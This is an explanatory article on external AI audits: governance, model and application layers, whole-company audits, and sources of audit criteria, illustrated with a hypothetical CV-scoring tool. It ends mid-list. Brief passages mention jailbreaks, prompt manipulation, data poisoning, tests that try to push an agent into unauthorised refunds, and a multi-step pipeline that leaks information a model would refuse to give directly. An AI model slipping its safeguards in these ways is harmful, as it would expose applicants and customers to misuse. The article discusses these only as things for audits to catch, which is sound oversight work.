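# External Auditing of AI Systems: Governance Audits, Technical Audits and the Design of an Audit Regime

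## What an external AI audit is

An external AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, by an independent party that gathers evidence and reports a judgement to others. For example, a consultancy might check whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than men, or an outside team might read an AI company's internal records and interview its staff to find out whether the company follows its published safety policy. "Third-party audit" means the same thing, and the auditee is the organisation being examined.

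*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing broadly, as a "systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence" about an entity's actions or properties and communicating the result to the people it concerns. The entity can be an AI system, an organisation, a process or a combination of these. Some researchers use the word more narrowly, to mean giving a system different inputs and studying its outputs. Under the narrow definition, a company with no working procedure for catching dangerous models could still pass an audit if the one model tested behaved well. The drawback of the broad definition is that hearing a company "has had an audit" tells people almost nothing until they know what the auditor examined.

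### Evaluation, certification and internal review

An evaluation measures some property of an AI system. TruthfulQA, for instance, uses 817 questions in 38 subject areas to score how truthful a language model's answers are, as a percentage. The percentage doesn't establish what score would be good enough, or for what use. It becomes audit evidence when an independent party compares it with a stated requirement (the audit criterion) and reports whether the model meets that requirement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes roughly the same distinction. It defines evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses, and verification as a check on one specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used in training. In this scheme, an audit uses both to assure outsiders that the auditee's statements are accurate or that the auditee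 meets the applicable standards.

Few people keep to this vocabulary. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, complains that policymakers and practitioners use "audit", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" interchangeably. Bogen uses "evaluate" to mean judging whether a safeguard is adequate, which is closer to what Brundage and colleagues mean by an audit. Red-teaming is adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave, but it can have different aims, so a developer that reports only that it "red-teamed" a model has not told the reader which kind it did. Bogen points out that organisers who want to discover harms nobody has thought of need a large and varied group with free rein, while those testing whether a particular safeguard holds may do better with a few specialists and a fixed protocol.

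Certification is a formal declaration that a product meets a standard, and the certifier usually bases it on an audit. Under the European Union's AI Act, certain high-risk systems, including some biometric ones, need the approval of a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. According to Verma, Padh and Thelisson's *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), the notified body reads the technical documentation, checks the risk management procedures and tests the system. An audit report can include mixed findings that a certificate cannot, such as that a system meets some criteria, fails another, and lacks enough evidence for a judgement on a further one. Accreditation recognises the auditor as competent and does not assess the AI system. On a UK government blog, RTAU (2021) lists the standards that each activity needs: safety or performance standards for judging the system,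 audit standards for what to measure and how, and professional standards for accrediting the people who do the work.

Internal review is harder to separate from auditing, because a company's own staff can do nearly everything an external auditor does, often with better access. An internal audit team might check the source code, the training data and the model's quality before a release. But companies rarely share the results with outsiders, as Verma and colleagues note, and outsiders have little reason to believe them. Mökander and colleagues add that internal auditors may collude with the people they examine, and that managers can ignore findings that threaten the business. An external auditor, such as a notified body, is more credible but sees less of what happens inside the company. Mökander and colleagues conclude that language models need external audits, mainly because competition gives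 developers a strong incentive to go easy on themselves.

### Where the practice comes from

The word "audit" came to AI from two traditions that do not fit together well. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces the financial tradition to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. In the 1980s accountants began to assess whether a company's processes would catch risks in advance, as well as checking past transactions. Mökander also cites the observation by Michael Power, author of *The Audit Society*, that financial auditing is a "ritual of verification" whose primary function is to produce comfort.

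The other tradition comes from social science, where an audit is a field experiment. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed such studies to detect racial discrimination by landlords. In a common later version, researchers send employers résumés that differ only in a name that signals the applicant's race. A 2004 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan found that résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. The employers do not know about the test, and its purpose is to expose discrimination.

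*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) applied this second kind of audit to computing. It opens with SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines ran for travel agents across the United States. Employees noticed that agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, and adjusted the ranking so that American's flights came up first. The airline's president told Congress that this advantage was the competitive reason for building the system. Sandvig and colleagues proposed that researchers test online platforms much as they had tested landlords, except that an audit would usually target one named platform instead of estimating how common discrimination was across many. Mökander and colleagues date the start of AI auditing as a field of study to this paper.

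A commercial market followed, though a small one. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), Rumman Chowdhury, who then ran machine-learning ethics at Twitter, put the number of reputable firms at between 10 and 20. Their usual subject was one system in one use. Large language models do not have one use, and the company that trains such a model has limited knowledge of what others will build on it. Mökander and colleagues responded by combining three older practices:

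- IT auditing, in which auditors assess a company's software development and quality management;
- model testing in computer science, which examines the properties of the model itself;
- product certification, in which auditors check that consumer goods are legal and safe before they go on sale.

They used these to build a three-layer scheme covering the organisation, the model and the application. It does not include the covert field experiment, the method the field started with.

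Demand for audits has since shifted towards frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. Independent audits are the distinguishing feature of Illinois's law on these developers, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that an OpenAI executive has endorsed a plan for compulsory third-party reviews. Most recently, leading AI companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX in its report on the agreement. Auditors hired by the companies they audit belong to the financial line, which produces comfort, and this is part of what worries critics. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment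 Right* (Bogen et al.) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

### Kinds of audit

A compliance audit compares the auditee with an existing standard. A simple example is the four-fifths rule in US guidelines on fair hiring. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group, and a result below four-fifths, or 0.8, is a sign of adverse impact. *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), a report by the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), gives an example in which 75% of men and 70% of women pass an assessment. The ratio is 0.70/0.75, or 0.93, which is above the threshold of 0.8.

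A risk audit starts from an open question. In the same work, ORCAA asked people with a stake in a hiring tool, "How could this fail, and what would that mean for you?" The tool's maker, HireVue, was sending about 5% of video answers to human reviewers because they contained too little to score. The audit prompted an analysis, which showed that this rate differed between ethnic groups. HireVue traced much of the gap to very short answers such as "I don't know" and began to score those by algorithm. An auditor who only computed pass-rate ratios could easily have missed this. However, a risk audit has no agreed point at which the auditee has passed. Compliance audits have the opposite weakness, since they need settled standards, and Mökander and colleagues thought this more serious for language models in 2023 because few such standards existed.

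Adversarial auditors work without the company's help or privileged access. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini audited Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition tool, this way and showed racial and gender bias in it. In a collaborative audit, the company gives the auditor access and works with them on what to fix, as HireVue did with ORCAA. Mökander and colleagues hold that auditing language models requires collaboration, because only the developer has the access and much of the expertise. But they also describe an audit that led to improvements without collaboration. Researchers published the error rates of commercial systems that classify faces by gender, which were higher for darker-skinned women, and all the providers quickly improved their models. Collaboration can also give the company too much control over the audit. Chowdhury told The Markup of declining audits because the company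 demanded to review the results before publication.

The timing of an audit also affects what it can achieve. Before deployment, an auditor can still prevent harm. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested frontier models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that they found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. This testing was narrower than a full audit. After deployment, an auditor can see how the system affects people. ProPublica, a news organisation, examined COMPAS, a tool that the US justice system was already using to predict reoffending. It found bias against defendants of colour, but by then the tool had affected real cases.

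An audit of a deployed system can be continuous, or it can be a snapshot, made once or at intervals. ORCAA's work at HireVue in April and May 2020 was a snapshot. The Markup describes a continuous approach, in which a dashboard from the company Arthur monitors an algorithm in use and would alert a lender if it began rejecting more women months after launch. Snapshots go out of date quickly when developers keep changing the product. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion about a frontier system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want audit findings to expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold.

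### The decisions that make up an audit regime

An audit regime is the rules and institutions that determine who is audited and on what terms. It can be reduced to seven decisions. Where no law settles them, the auditor and the auditee do so together, as happened at HireVue, which sells software that scores job candidates on video interviews and games. Its customers at the time included Walmart and Goldman Sachs.

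| Decision | What it settles | ORCAA's audit of HireVue |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Which organisation, system or use the auditor examines | Ready-made assessments for early-career candidates |
| Criteria | The requirements for the judgement | US fair-hiring guidelines, plus concerns that stakeholders raised |
| Auditor | Who does the work, and who chooses and pays them | ORCAA, at HireVue's invitation |
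| Access | What the auditor may see | Documents and staff; HireVue says it set no limits |
| Tests | How the auditor gathers evidence | Interviews and a review of HireVue's own testing procedures |
| Report | Who learns the result, and in what words | A public eight-page report and a HireVue press release |
| Consequence | What follows from the result | A list of tasks for HireVue, with no independent check on completion |

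Several rows are debatable. ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data, and it relied on HireVue's word about which fixes were in place. But it disclosed the scope of its work and the assurances it had accepted. It wrote that the work was "not a comprehensive audit", that it had left out the custom assessments HireVue designs for individual clients, and that the case it studied was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. The work was probably good enough to support a modest conclusion about one product.

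ORCAA's report concluded that "the assessments", meaning the ready-made ones, "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted this sentence but replaced "the" with its own name in square brackets, so that the finding seemed to cover HireVue assessments in general. It also called the audited case "representative", a word ORCAA had declined to use. Several publications accused the company of mischaracterising the audit. HireVue answered that it had published the whole report, that the release did specify the scenario, and that ORCAA had asked to look at a single use. These points all seem to be true, but someone who read only the quotation would have been misled.

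They might also have misunderstood what the audit tested. ORCAA had checked whether the software's scores matched those that trained human reviewers would have given, or that candidates would have achieved in psychometric tests. That does not show whether high scorers do the job well, which an employer might well take "work as advertised" to mean. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of misunderstanding an expectations gap, in which the public believes that an audit guarantees more than the auditor's mandate covers. No rule at the time governed how a company could quote its auditor. Cathy O'Neil, who founded ORCAA and was well placed to correct the impression, told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit.

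## Deciding what to audit: the organisation, the model and the application

The scope of ORCAA's audit of HireVue was fairly simple, because one company had built the software and the auditors chose one part of it to study. Products built on general language models involve at least two companies, so it is harder to decide which company, or which part of its work, an auditor should examine.

A hypothetical software vendor sells employers a tool that reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100 for an advertised job. The vendor pays a much larger company, the developer, to use its general language model, and sends the model each CV with the job advert and written scoring instructions. Employers interview the applicants with the highest scores. If the tool is unfair to some applicants, the cause might lie in the model, in the vendor's instructions, or in how the developer manages a model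 that other companies depend on.

The three-layer scheme that Mökander and colleagues proposed in 2023 has a separate audit for each of these places.

| Audit | Object | Timing | Output | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's procedures, incentives and management | Before other companies adapt the model | A full report on weaknesses, usually confidential, with selected evidence for outsiders | The developer's managers and directors, then regulators and vendors |
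| Model | The general model and its training data | After initial training, before release | A report on capabilities and limitations | The developer and the vendors |
| Application | A product built on the model | Before deployment and continuously afterwards | Findings, at least in summary, and logs of the product's outputs | The public, regulators and the developer |

"Auditing large language models: a three-layered approach" aims to find the smallest set of audits that would together identify the risks of language models at a reasonable cost. It argues that governance and model audits should be compulsory for every company that builds and distributes such models, while application audits should be more selective.

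### Governance audits

The governance auditor has three tasks, which Mökander and colleagues regard as a minimum:

- reviewing whether the developer follows good practice, and whether its quality controls would catch risks specific to language models;
- creating an audit trail, which is a chronological record of the model's intended purpose, design choices, training data and tests;
- mapping who in the company is responsible for what, so that someone answers for failures.

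An outside reviewer is useful because a company's own quality staff may miss serious flaws through confirmation bias. Once the developer has recorded the model's purpose in the audit trail, it can also write limits on use into its contracts with vendors, and a later auditor can check whether a vendor kept to those limits.

Oddly, though, Mökander and colleagues list creating the trail among the auditor's tasks. An auditor who writes the record can hardly judge it independently afterwards. Elsewhere they speak of requiring developers to document their own choices, which makes more sense. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes software that a company could use to keep such a record. The software produces a tamper-evident log that links technical events, such as a training run or a deployment, to approvals and waivers,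 so that a reader can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. It is designed to work across organisations, which would help with the CV tool, because the developer and the vendor each hold half of its history.

Suppose the developer replaces the model every few weeks without changing the name customers use to access it, and nobody there is responsible for warning them. Testing the model or the CV tool would not reveal this, since both could perform well on the day of testing. A governance auditor would find it by reading the release procedure and asking who tells the customers.

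### Model audits

A model auditor aims to help the developer improve the model and to tell vendors what the model can't do. General models are hard to audit because they have no single task at which they can succeed or fail. Mökander and colleagues suggest two approaches. The auditor can inspect properties that don't depend on how the model is used, such as whether the training data is complete and consistent, although this is expensive for very large datasets. Alternatively, the auditor can test the model on many possible uses, then weight and combine the results. They expect testing to be more useful for judging performance.

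That leaves the choice of what to test. They recommend characteristics that relate to a social or ethical risk, carry over predictably to the products built on the model, and are measurable with existing methods. They give four examples:

- Performance is how well the model does on a range of tasks, often in comparison with people.
- Robustness is how well it copes with unexpected inputs, including those from attackers, and whether it works equally well for different groups of people.
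- Information security is how hard it is to extract training data from the model. Researchers have recovered names and social security numbers from language models in this way.
- Truthfulness covers both how often the model produces falsehoods and how bad the worst ones are.

"Information security" is narrower here than in ordinary use. It covers personal data leaking through the model's answers but not theft of the model. Discrimination is not on the list because, as Mökander and colleagues explain, what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the context and the jurisdiction. A model auditor can therefore find biases in the training data but can't say much about whether a hiring tool is fair.

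In the CV case, suppose robustness tests show that the model extracts 97% of job titles and dates correctly from documents by native English speakers, but only 88% from documents by people who learned English as adults. The vendor's auditor could discover this too, but would first have to think of the test, as would the auditor of every other product built on the same model.

Mökander and colleagues discuss the objection that auditors should leave general models alone and examine only the applications, where the harm happens. They call this a false dichotomy, because some risks are easier to manage earlier in the supply chain and developers are still responsible for risks they can reasonably foresee. The objection has some force, since nobody can say how much a nine-point difference in accuracy matters until the model has a use. But that is a reason to audit applications as well as models,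 and only a weak reason to make a hundred vendors each find the same flaw in the model.

### Application audits

An application audit has two parts, a functionality audit and an impact audit. In the functionality audit, the auditor checks that the product's purpose is legal and ethical, regardless of how well the product works, and that this purpose falls within the uses the developer intended for the model.

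In the impact audit, the auditor studies only the application's effects on users, on different groups and on the environment, not its purpose or design. Before deployment, the auditor tests the application in a sandbox (a controlled imitation of the real setting) and uses structured methods to try to foresee harm. After deployment, people can review the outputs periodically, or a program can monitor them and raise an alarm when they go outside set limits. Mökander and colleagues admit that impact audits are notoriously hard, because products and their surroundings change together and many effects are indirect.

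Suppose the vendor instructs the model to favour "continuous experience". The model follows the instruction accurately, and applicants who have taken long parental leave, most of them women, lose points. Of 1,000 men who apply, 300 reach the interview, and of 1,000 women, 210 do. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.21/0.30, or 0.70, below the four-fifths threshold. The developer's auditors could not have found this, because the instruction exists only at the vendor.

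### How faults get through between audits

Mökander and colleagues insist that the three audits give real assurance only if the auditors use one another's results. The model auditor should give its list of limitations to the application auditor, who checks whether the vendor has allowed for them. The governance auditor makes the developer state which uses it permits and prohibits, and the application auditor compares the product with that statement. Logs from products in use should go back to the developer, which can then redesign the model and correct its documentation. The governance auditor checks that the developer has a procedure for doing so.

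In the CV case, suppose the model auditor reports the model's trouble with second-language writers only to the developer. The vendor's auditor makes the usual comparisons in hiring, between men and women and between ethnic groups, and does not look at applicants' first language. The tool passes, although neither auditor has written anything false. The vendor's auditor also does not know that the developer replaces the model every few weeks, and so describes the results as if they will last.

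Information can also fail to travel back to the developer. Suppose an employer notices that strong candidates from abroad keep getting low scores and complains to the vendor, which adjusts its instructions to the model. The developer never hears about it, and a bank that uses the same model to read loan applications doesn't know it has the same problem.

Something similar happened in Barcelona with an older kind of system, a commercial platform called TalentClue that the city's employment agency, Barcelona Activa, uses to find candidates for employers. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analysed about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Men and women did about equally well overall, but for jobs with middling salaries, women reached the shortlist at 0.786 times the rate of men. The records included no candidates aged 55 and over, although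 people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

It was much harder to establish the cause. TalentClue's maker did not disclose the platform's matching and ranking methods, or any fairness tests it had run, to the agency or the auditor. The agency's staff did not record their search terms, and the agency did not systematically track what happened to candidates after it sent employers a shortlist. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and work experience, which might account for some of the differences. An application auditor can therefore carefully analyse a large dataset and still be unable to tell the agency, the platform or the employers which of them should change something.

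Governance and technical audits also depend on each other within a single company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. An audit of the company's safeguards can establish whether it would detect a jailbreak, but only tests on the model show how often jailbreaks succeed. A governance auditor can establish who has the authority to stop a release, but that doesn't show that the filters work, and the company may still bypass a well-designed procedure under commercial pressure. Conversely, a good test result is weak evidence about next month's model if nobody is responsible for repeating the test.

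### The seven claims behind the scheme

Mökander and colleagues derive the scheme from seven claims about auditing language models:

1. Checking compliance is not enough, because, apart from the shortage of standards, the rules of one sector do not fit a model with many uses.
2. The auditors must be external, because internal ones are too close to the company.
3. Developers and auditors must actively collaborate, because developers have the resources and the expertise.
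4. Both governance and technical audits are necessary, because some problems, such as careless sourcing of training data, arise long before there is a product.
5. Technical audits need substantially new methods, because the existing ones suit systems with one well-defined function.
6. Model audits will be especially important, because developers know little about future products and so must tell vendors what the model's limits are.
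7. Some auditing must continue after release, because models show unexpected capabilities and some systems go on learning.

To reach these claims, they reviewed 126 documents and compared the problems that language models raise with what existing kinds of audit can do. They then refined the scheme through more than 20 interviews with researchers, auditors, developers and policymakers, but did not test it on a company. The nearest thing to a field test is in Mökander's doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), which includes a version of the three-layer scheme. Mökander spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an audit against its own ethical principles. The thesis concludes that such audits have significant limitations but can help organisations manage some ethical risks. This is useful evidence about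 governance audits, but it comes from one company, which also funded the research, and it does not test whether the three layers work together.

The claims therefore depend on their reasoning, which is fairly sound for most of them. The claims about compliance, governance, new methods and model audits (1, 4, 5 and 6) all follow more or less from the fact that a general model has many uses its developer can't foresee. The compliance claim is somewhat dated. Developers of the most capable models now have to deal with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so auditors have more to check against than in 2023, though still nothing that covers every use.

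The case for external auditors gives outsiders good reason not to rely on internal audits, but it doesn't show that external audits are effective.

The claim about collaboration is the weakest. Mökander and colleagues write that previous research has shown audits to be most effective when auditors and developers work together, but the only source they cite is Michael Power's *The Audit Society*, a 1997 book about auditing in general. Their own example counts against the claim, since the face-classification systems improved without any collaboration. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that an auditor who needs internal records must get them from the developer, though a law could require an unwilling company to provide them.

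The claim about continuous auditing is right, I think most auditors would agree, but partly for a different reason.

Once trained, a language model does not keep learning while people use it, as Mökander and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly everything around it changes, however, including the instructions, the software and the people who use it. In Barcelona, the shortlisting gap between men and women fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, according to Galdón-Clavell, so an audit in either year would have given a wrong impression of the other.

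### Gaps in the scheme

The scheme depends on auditors passing results to one another, but nobody is responsible for making sure they do. Mökander and colleagues say that different organisations can carry out the three audits, since each needs different skills. They do not settle who the auditors should be, but mention five possible arrangements, ranging from private firms to an international body. They also expect governance reports to stay mostly confidential. An auditor of the CV tool might therefore have no right to see the governance report, and might not know who wrote it.

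The layers also overlap, as Mökander and colleagues admit. Training data belongs in both the governance audit, because collecting it is part of development, and the model audit, because the model reflects its biases. Two auditors might duplicate the work of checking it, or each might assume the other has checked it and leave it unchecked.

Another gap concerns vendors that build on other firms' models. Mökander and colleagues considered governance audits for these companies but decided against them because there are so many. But someone at the CV vendor wrote the instruction about continuous experience, and perhaps nobody reviewed it. An application auditor can get that instruction removed without checking how the vendor approves new instructions. The unrecorded search terms in Barcelona show a similar weakness in the organisation that used the system.

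The proposal puts continuous monitoring mainly in the application layer, the only layer it would not make compulsory everywhere. Many products might therefore go without the audit that claim 7 treats as essential. That audit also would not cover a model that the developer uses only internally, because there is no outside product to monitor.

Some components fall between the model and the application. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that auditors mostly test either the general model alone or the finished application as a black box, and overlook the filters, databases and outside services that connect them. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's internal support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the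 situation as a mental health crisis, and the language model writes a response to a crisis. The passing remark ends up as a formal report, although each component has done roughly what its maker intended.

The CV tool could fail in the same way. Suppose the vendor uses a third company's software to turn PDFs into text, and it scrambles two-column CVs. The model auditor never sees this software. The application auditor may notice that some good applicants get low scores, but will have trouble finding out why without examining the steps between the PDF and the score. Neumann and Singh want auditors to study these interactions directly, in addition to testing models. They offer this as a direction for research, and no method for it exists yet.

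### Later versions

Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, extended the scheme to systems that produce images, audio and code. They kept the three layers but dropped truthfulness from the characteristics for model audits. They do not explain the omission, though they remark that truthfulness is hard to define in a way that applies everywhere, and it is especially hard to define for a picture. They also dropped collaboration from the general design principles, although they still think governance audits often work best when they are collaborative. They added a warning that any fixed procedure will go out of date as systems become more autonomous and adaptable.

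*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the field into governance, security and model audits. A security audit examines how well a developer protects its technology and data from unauthorised access, through both physical and computer security. This covers what the narrow 2023 definition of information security left out. If the developer stores applicants' CVs on a badly protected server, a security auditor should find out, whereas a model auditor who tries to extract training data would not.

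However, Stein and colleagues leave out product audits, because their subject is the development and supply of advanced models. Their model audits include a model's wider effects on society, but nobody in their scheme would examine the CV tool itself. The omission is reasonable because they want to work out what governments should audit directly, but their three categories are not an updated list of everything that needs an audit.

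### The whole company as the unit

Brundage and colleagues go further and argue that the most important thing to audit is the company as a whole. Their concern is what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor reaches a correct conclusion about one part of a company and then someone treats it as a conclusion about the company's overall risk. They describe four of these, and each could affect the CV tool:

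- Portfolio blindness means judging a developer by its most visible system. Developers have many versions of their models, including research models, previews for partners and copies adapted for particular customers. The auditors might test the flagship while the CV vendor buys a smaller, cheaper version that they never saw.
- Configuration drift means that the settings around a model change after the audit. The developer might loosen a filter, or begin to send some requests to a different model, so that the audit no longer describes what the vendor receives.
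- Non-compositional safety means that safe parts can form an unsafe whole. A model might refuse to guess whether an applicant is pregnant when a user asks outright. A tool that has the model search for the applicant online, summarise the results and then produce a score could let the same information in through steps that each look harmless.
- Boundary mismatch means that a company protects its public product well and its internal systems badly. A thief who copies the model can run it without any of the safeguards that the auditors tested.

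To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. They include hardware, which the 2023 scheme leaves out, because a developer that can't account for its computing power may be running a model that the auditors don't know about.

A whole-company audit covers more than a governance audit. A governance auditor studies procedures and responsibilities, while a whole-company auditor also examines the models, security and hardware, and asks whether the systems under test are typical of the company's other systems.

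The four errors are convincing as warnings, and theft is a real risk, since Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen. There is less evidence that whole-company audits would do better in practice. When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, the kind of auditing they propose did not exist beyond a few early examples at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. A company is also so large that an auditor will always have to leave things out, and will need to state clearly what was left out.

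Their proposal is better understood as an extension of the governance and model layers than as a replacement for all three layers. They name layered schemes among the work they build on. They exclude companies that only deploy other firms' models, such as the CV vendor, and say that managing risk will also require assessments of particular uses in particular sectors. A whole-company audit of the developer could well reveal the unannounced model changes, the untested cheaper version and the trouble with second-language writers, but it would not reveal the instruction about continuous experience.

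Brundage and colleagues add that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model that company uses, so the vendor's auditor would still depend on the developer's auditor. Under their proposal, outsiders may get only a summarised or redacted report, and a summary of an entire company's risks could easily omit a nine-point difference in how well its model reads CVs.

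## Choosing the criteria the auditor judges against

Suppose the auditor of the CV tool has found that women reach the interview at 0.70 times the rate of men. Whether the tool passes depends on the requirement, and the vendor's contract might require only that it "manage bias adequately". Without misapplying that contract, one auditor could pass the tool after reading the vendor's bias policy and confirming that its staff have attended training, while another could calculate the ratio and fail it.

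### What makes a criterion auditable

An auditable criterion names the object the auditor examines, the evidence the auditor uses and the condition for passing. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, define audit criteria as verifiable or observable conditions, all of which a system must satisfy. Each must let the auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence available during the audit. The vague duty in the contract could become:

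- **Object:** the CV tool, with its language model and scoring instructions, as employers used it from 1 January to 31 December.
- **Evidence:** the complete log of scores and interview invitations, matched to the sex that each applicant declared. The auditor calculates the rates.
- **Condition:** in every job category with at least 200 applicants of each sex, the lower interview rate is at least 0.80 of the higher. If more than 10% of applicants in a category declared no sex, the auditor reports that the evidence is insufficient.

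If the ratio in one of these categories is 0.70, any two auditors who apply this criterion will report a failure. The minimum of 200 applicants helps prevent disagreement over small samples. In a category with 20 men and 20 women, employers might invite six men and four women, giving a ratio of 0.67, but a gap of two people could easily be chance. The 0.80 threshold comes from the four-fifths rule, while the 200 and the 10% are judgement calls that someone has to make before the audit begins.

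A precise criterion can still be the wrong one. Mökander and colleagues point out that some definitions of fairness are mutually exclusive. Suppose 400 of 1,000 male applicants and 300 of 1,000 female applicants are qualified for a job, and the tool selects three quarters of the qualified applicants of each sex and nobody else. Qualified men and women have the same chance of selection, but 300 men and 225 women reach the interview, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.75, which fails the test. An auditor who chose the definition of fairness alone would be setting the rule as well as applying it. Because definitions can conflict, Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, want the parties to agree on one beforehand.

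The rewritten criterion is also too narrow to detect the tool's trouble with people who learned English as adults. ISAE 3000, an international standard for non-financial assurance, requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and this one does badly on completeness. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less useful once people treat it as a target, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) applies it to audits. An employer could game this criterion by inviting more women to interviews to raise the ratio, then hiring none of them.

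### Where criteria come from

Auditors can choose criteria from many documents. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) catalogued tools for AI auditing, and the largest group, with 184 entries, was for identifying and managing standards. Most of these were general, such as statements of principle and checklists. One auditor described collating several standards by hand because they had no single resource that covered explainability, privacy and transparency.

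The main sources would lead an auditor of the CV vendor to check quite different things.

| Source of criteria | What the auditor would check | How an unfair tool could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Statute, such as New York City's hiring law | Whether there is a recent, published comparison of selection rates | The law sets no minimum ratio |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the vendor has a working system for managing AI risks | The vendor sets its own objectives |
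| NIST's risk framework | Which of the framework's outcomes the vendor has achieved | There is no pass mark |
| SOC 2 | Controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | Fairness is not one of the five subjects |
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards and outside tests, if the vendor submits the tool as an AI agent | Some requirements are to run a test, with no minimum score |
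| European harmonised standards | Whether the tool meets detailed specifications under the AI Act | Depends on the final text |
| The model developer's safety framework | Whether the developer kept its promises | The promises may not mention hiring |

A statute binds companies that would never volunteer for an audit. But according to Lam and colleagues, a very specific rule will not suit every system, and a very general one is too easy to satisfy. The AI Act's rule on bias is general. It requires providers of high-risk systems to take "appropriate measures" against bias in their data, which is not much clearer than "manage bias adequately".

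The European Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the detail in harmonised standards. A provider that meets such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The standards are late, and in September 2025 Verma and colleagues expected them to take still more time, with codes of practice filling the gap for general-purpose models. The first draft standard, on quality management, went out for public comment that October, and in November the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems. Where no harmonised standard is available, a notified body must decide for itself what "appropriate" means.

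ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how a company manages AI. The company sets a policy and objectives, assesses its risks, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. A certification body then checks that the company does all this. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certification bodies. Suppose the CV vendor's objective is to review bias every quarter. It could record a ratio of 0.70 four times and arguably keep its certificate, provided it also documented a decision to accept the risk.

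The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST issued in 2023, is voluntary. It groups desirable outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome is that the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. An auditor can check for the documents, but NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. The framework is therefore more useful as a source of questions for a risk audit than as criteria for a compliance audit.

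In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant assesses a company's information systems against criteria written by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports a plan to add "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, training data poisoning and the risks of automated decisions. Points of focus illustrate how a company might meet a criterion and are not separate requirements.

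AIUC-1 is a newer standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as issuing refunds. In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The customer gets both a SOC 2 examination and AIUC-1 certification, and an assessor repeats the technical tests every quarter.

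It makes sense to pair a review of controls with adversarial testing because each covers something the other lacks. A SOC 2 examination might confirm that only authorised staff can change an agent's settings, but include no attempt to trick the agent. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, uses the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The control objective is that the agent uses only approved payment tools, within set limits. An assessor reviews configuration files, transaction limits and logs as evidence, then tries to make the agent exceed its authority.

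This is close to an auditable criterion, but it lacks a condition for passing, since the report records "acceptance criteria" that somebody has to choose for each deployment. Another requirement, which myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* reproduces, is that the company have outside experts test for invented answers at least every three months, but it sets no rate of invented answers at which the agent fails. AIUC-1 also does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its systems to submit.

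It matters who writes these documents. KPMG, which is joining the consortium behind AIUC-1 and has had one of its agents certified, describes the members as more than 250 security leaders from large US companies. Security leaders will probably notice a data leak sooner than they would notice a hiring tool that marks down women returning from parental leave.

### An audit modelled on financial audit

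Lam and colleagues build a whole method around auditable criteria, which they call the criterion audit. It has four defining features:

- The criteria are standardised and public.
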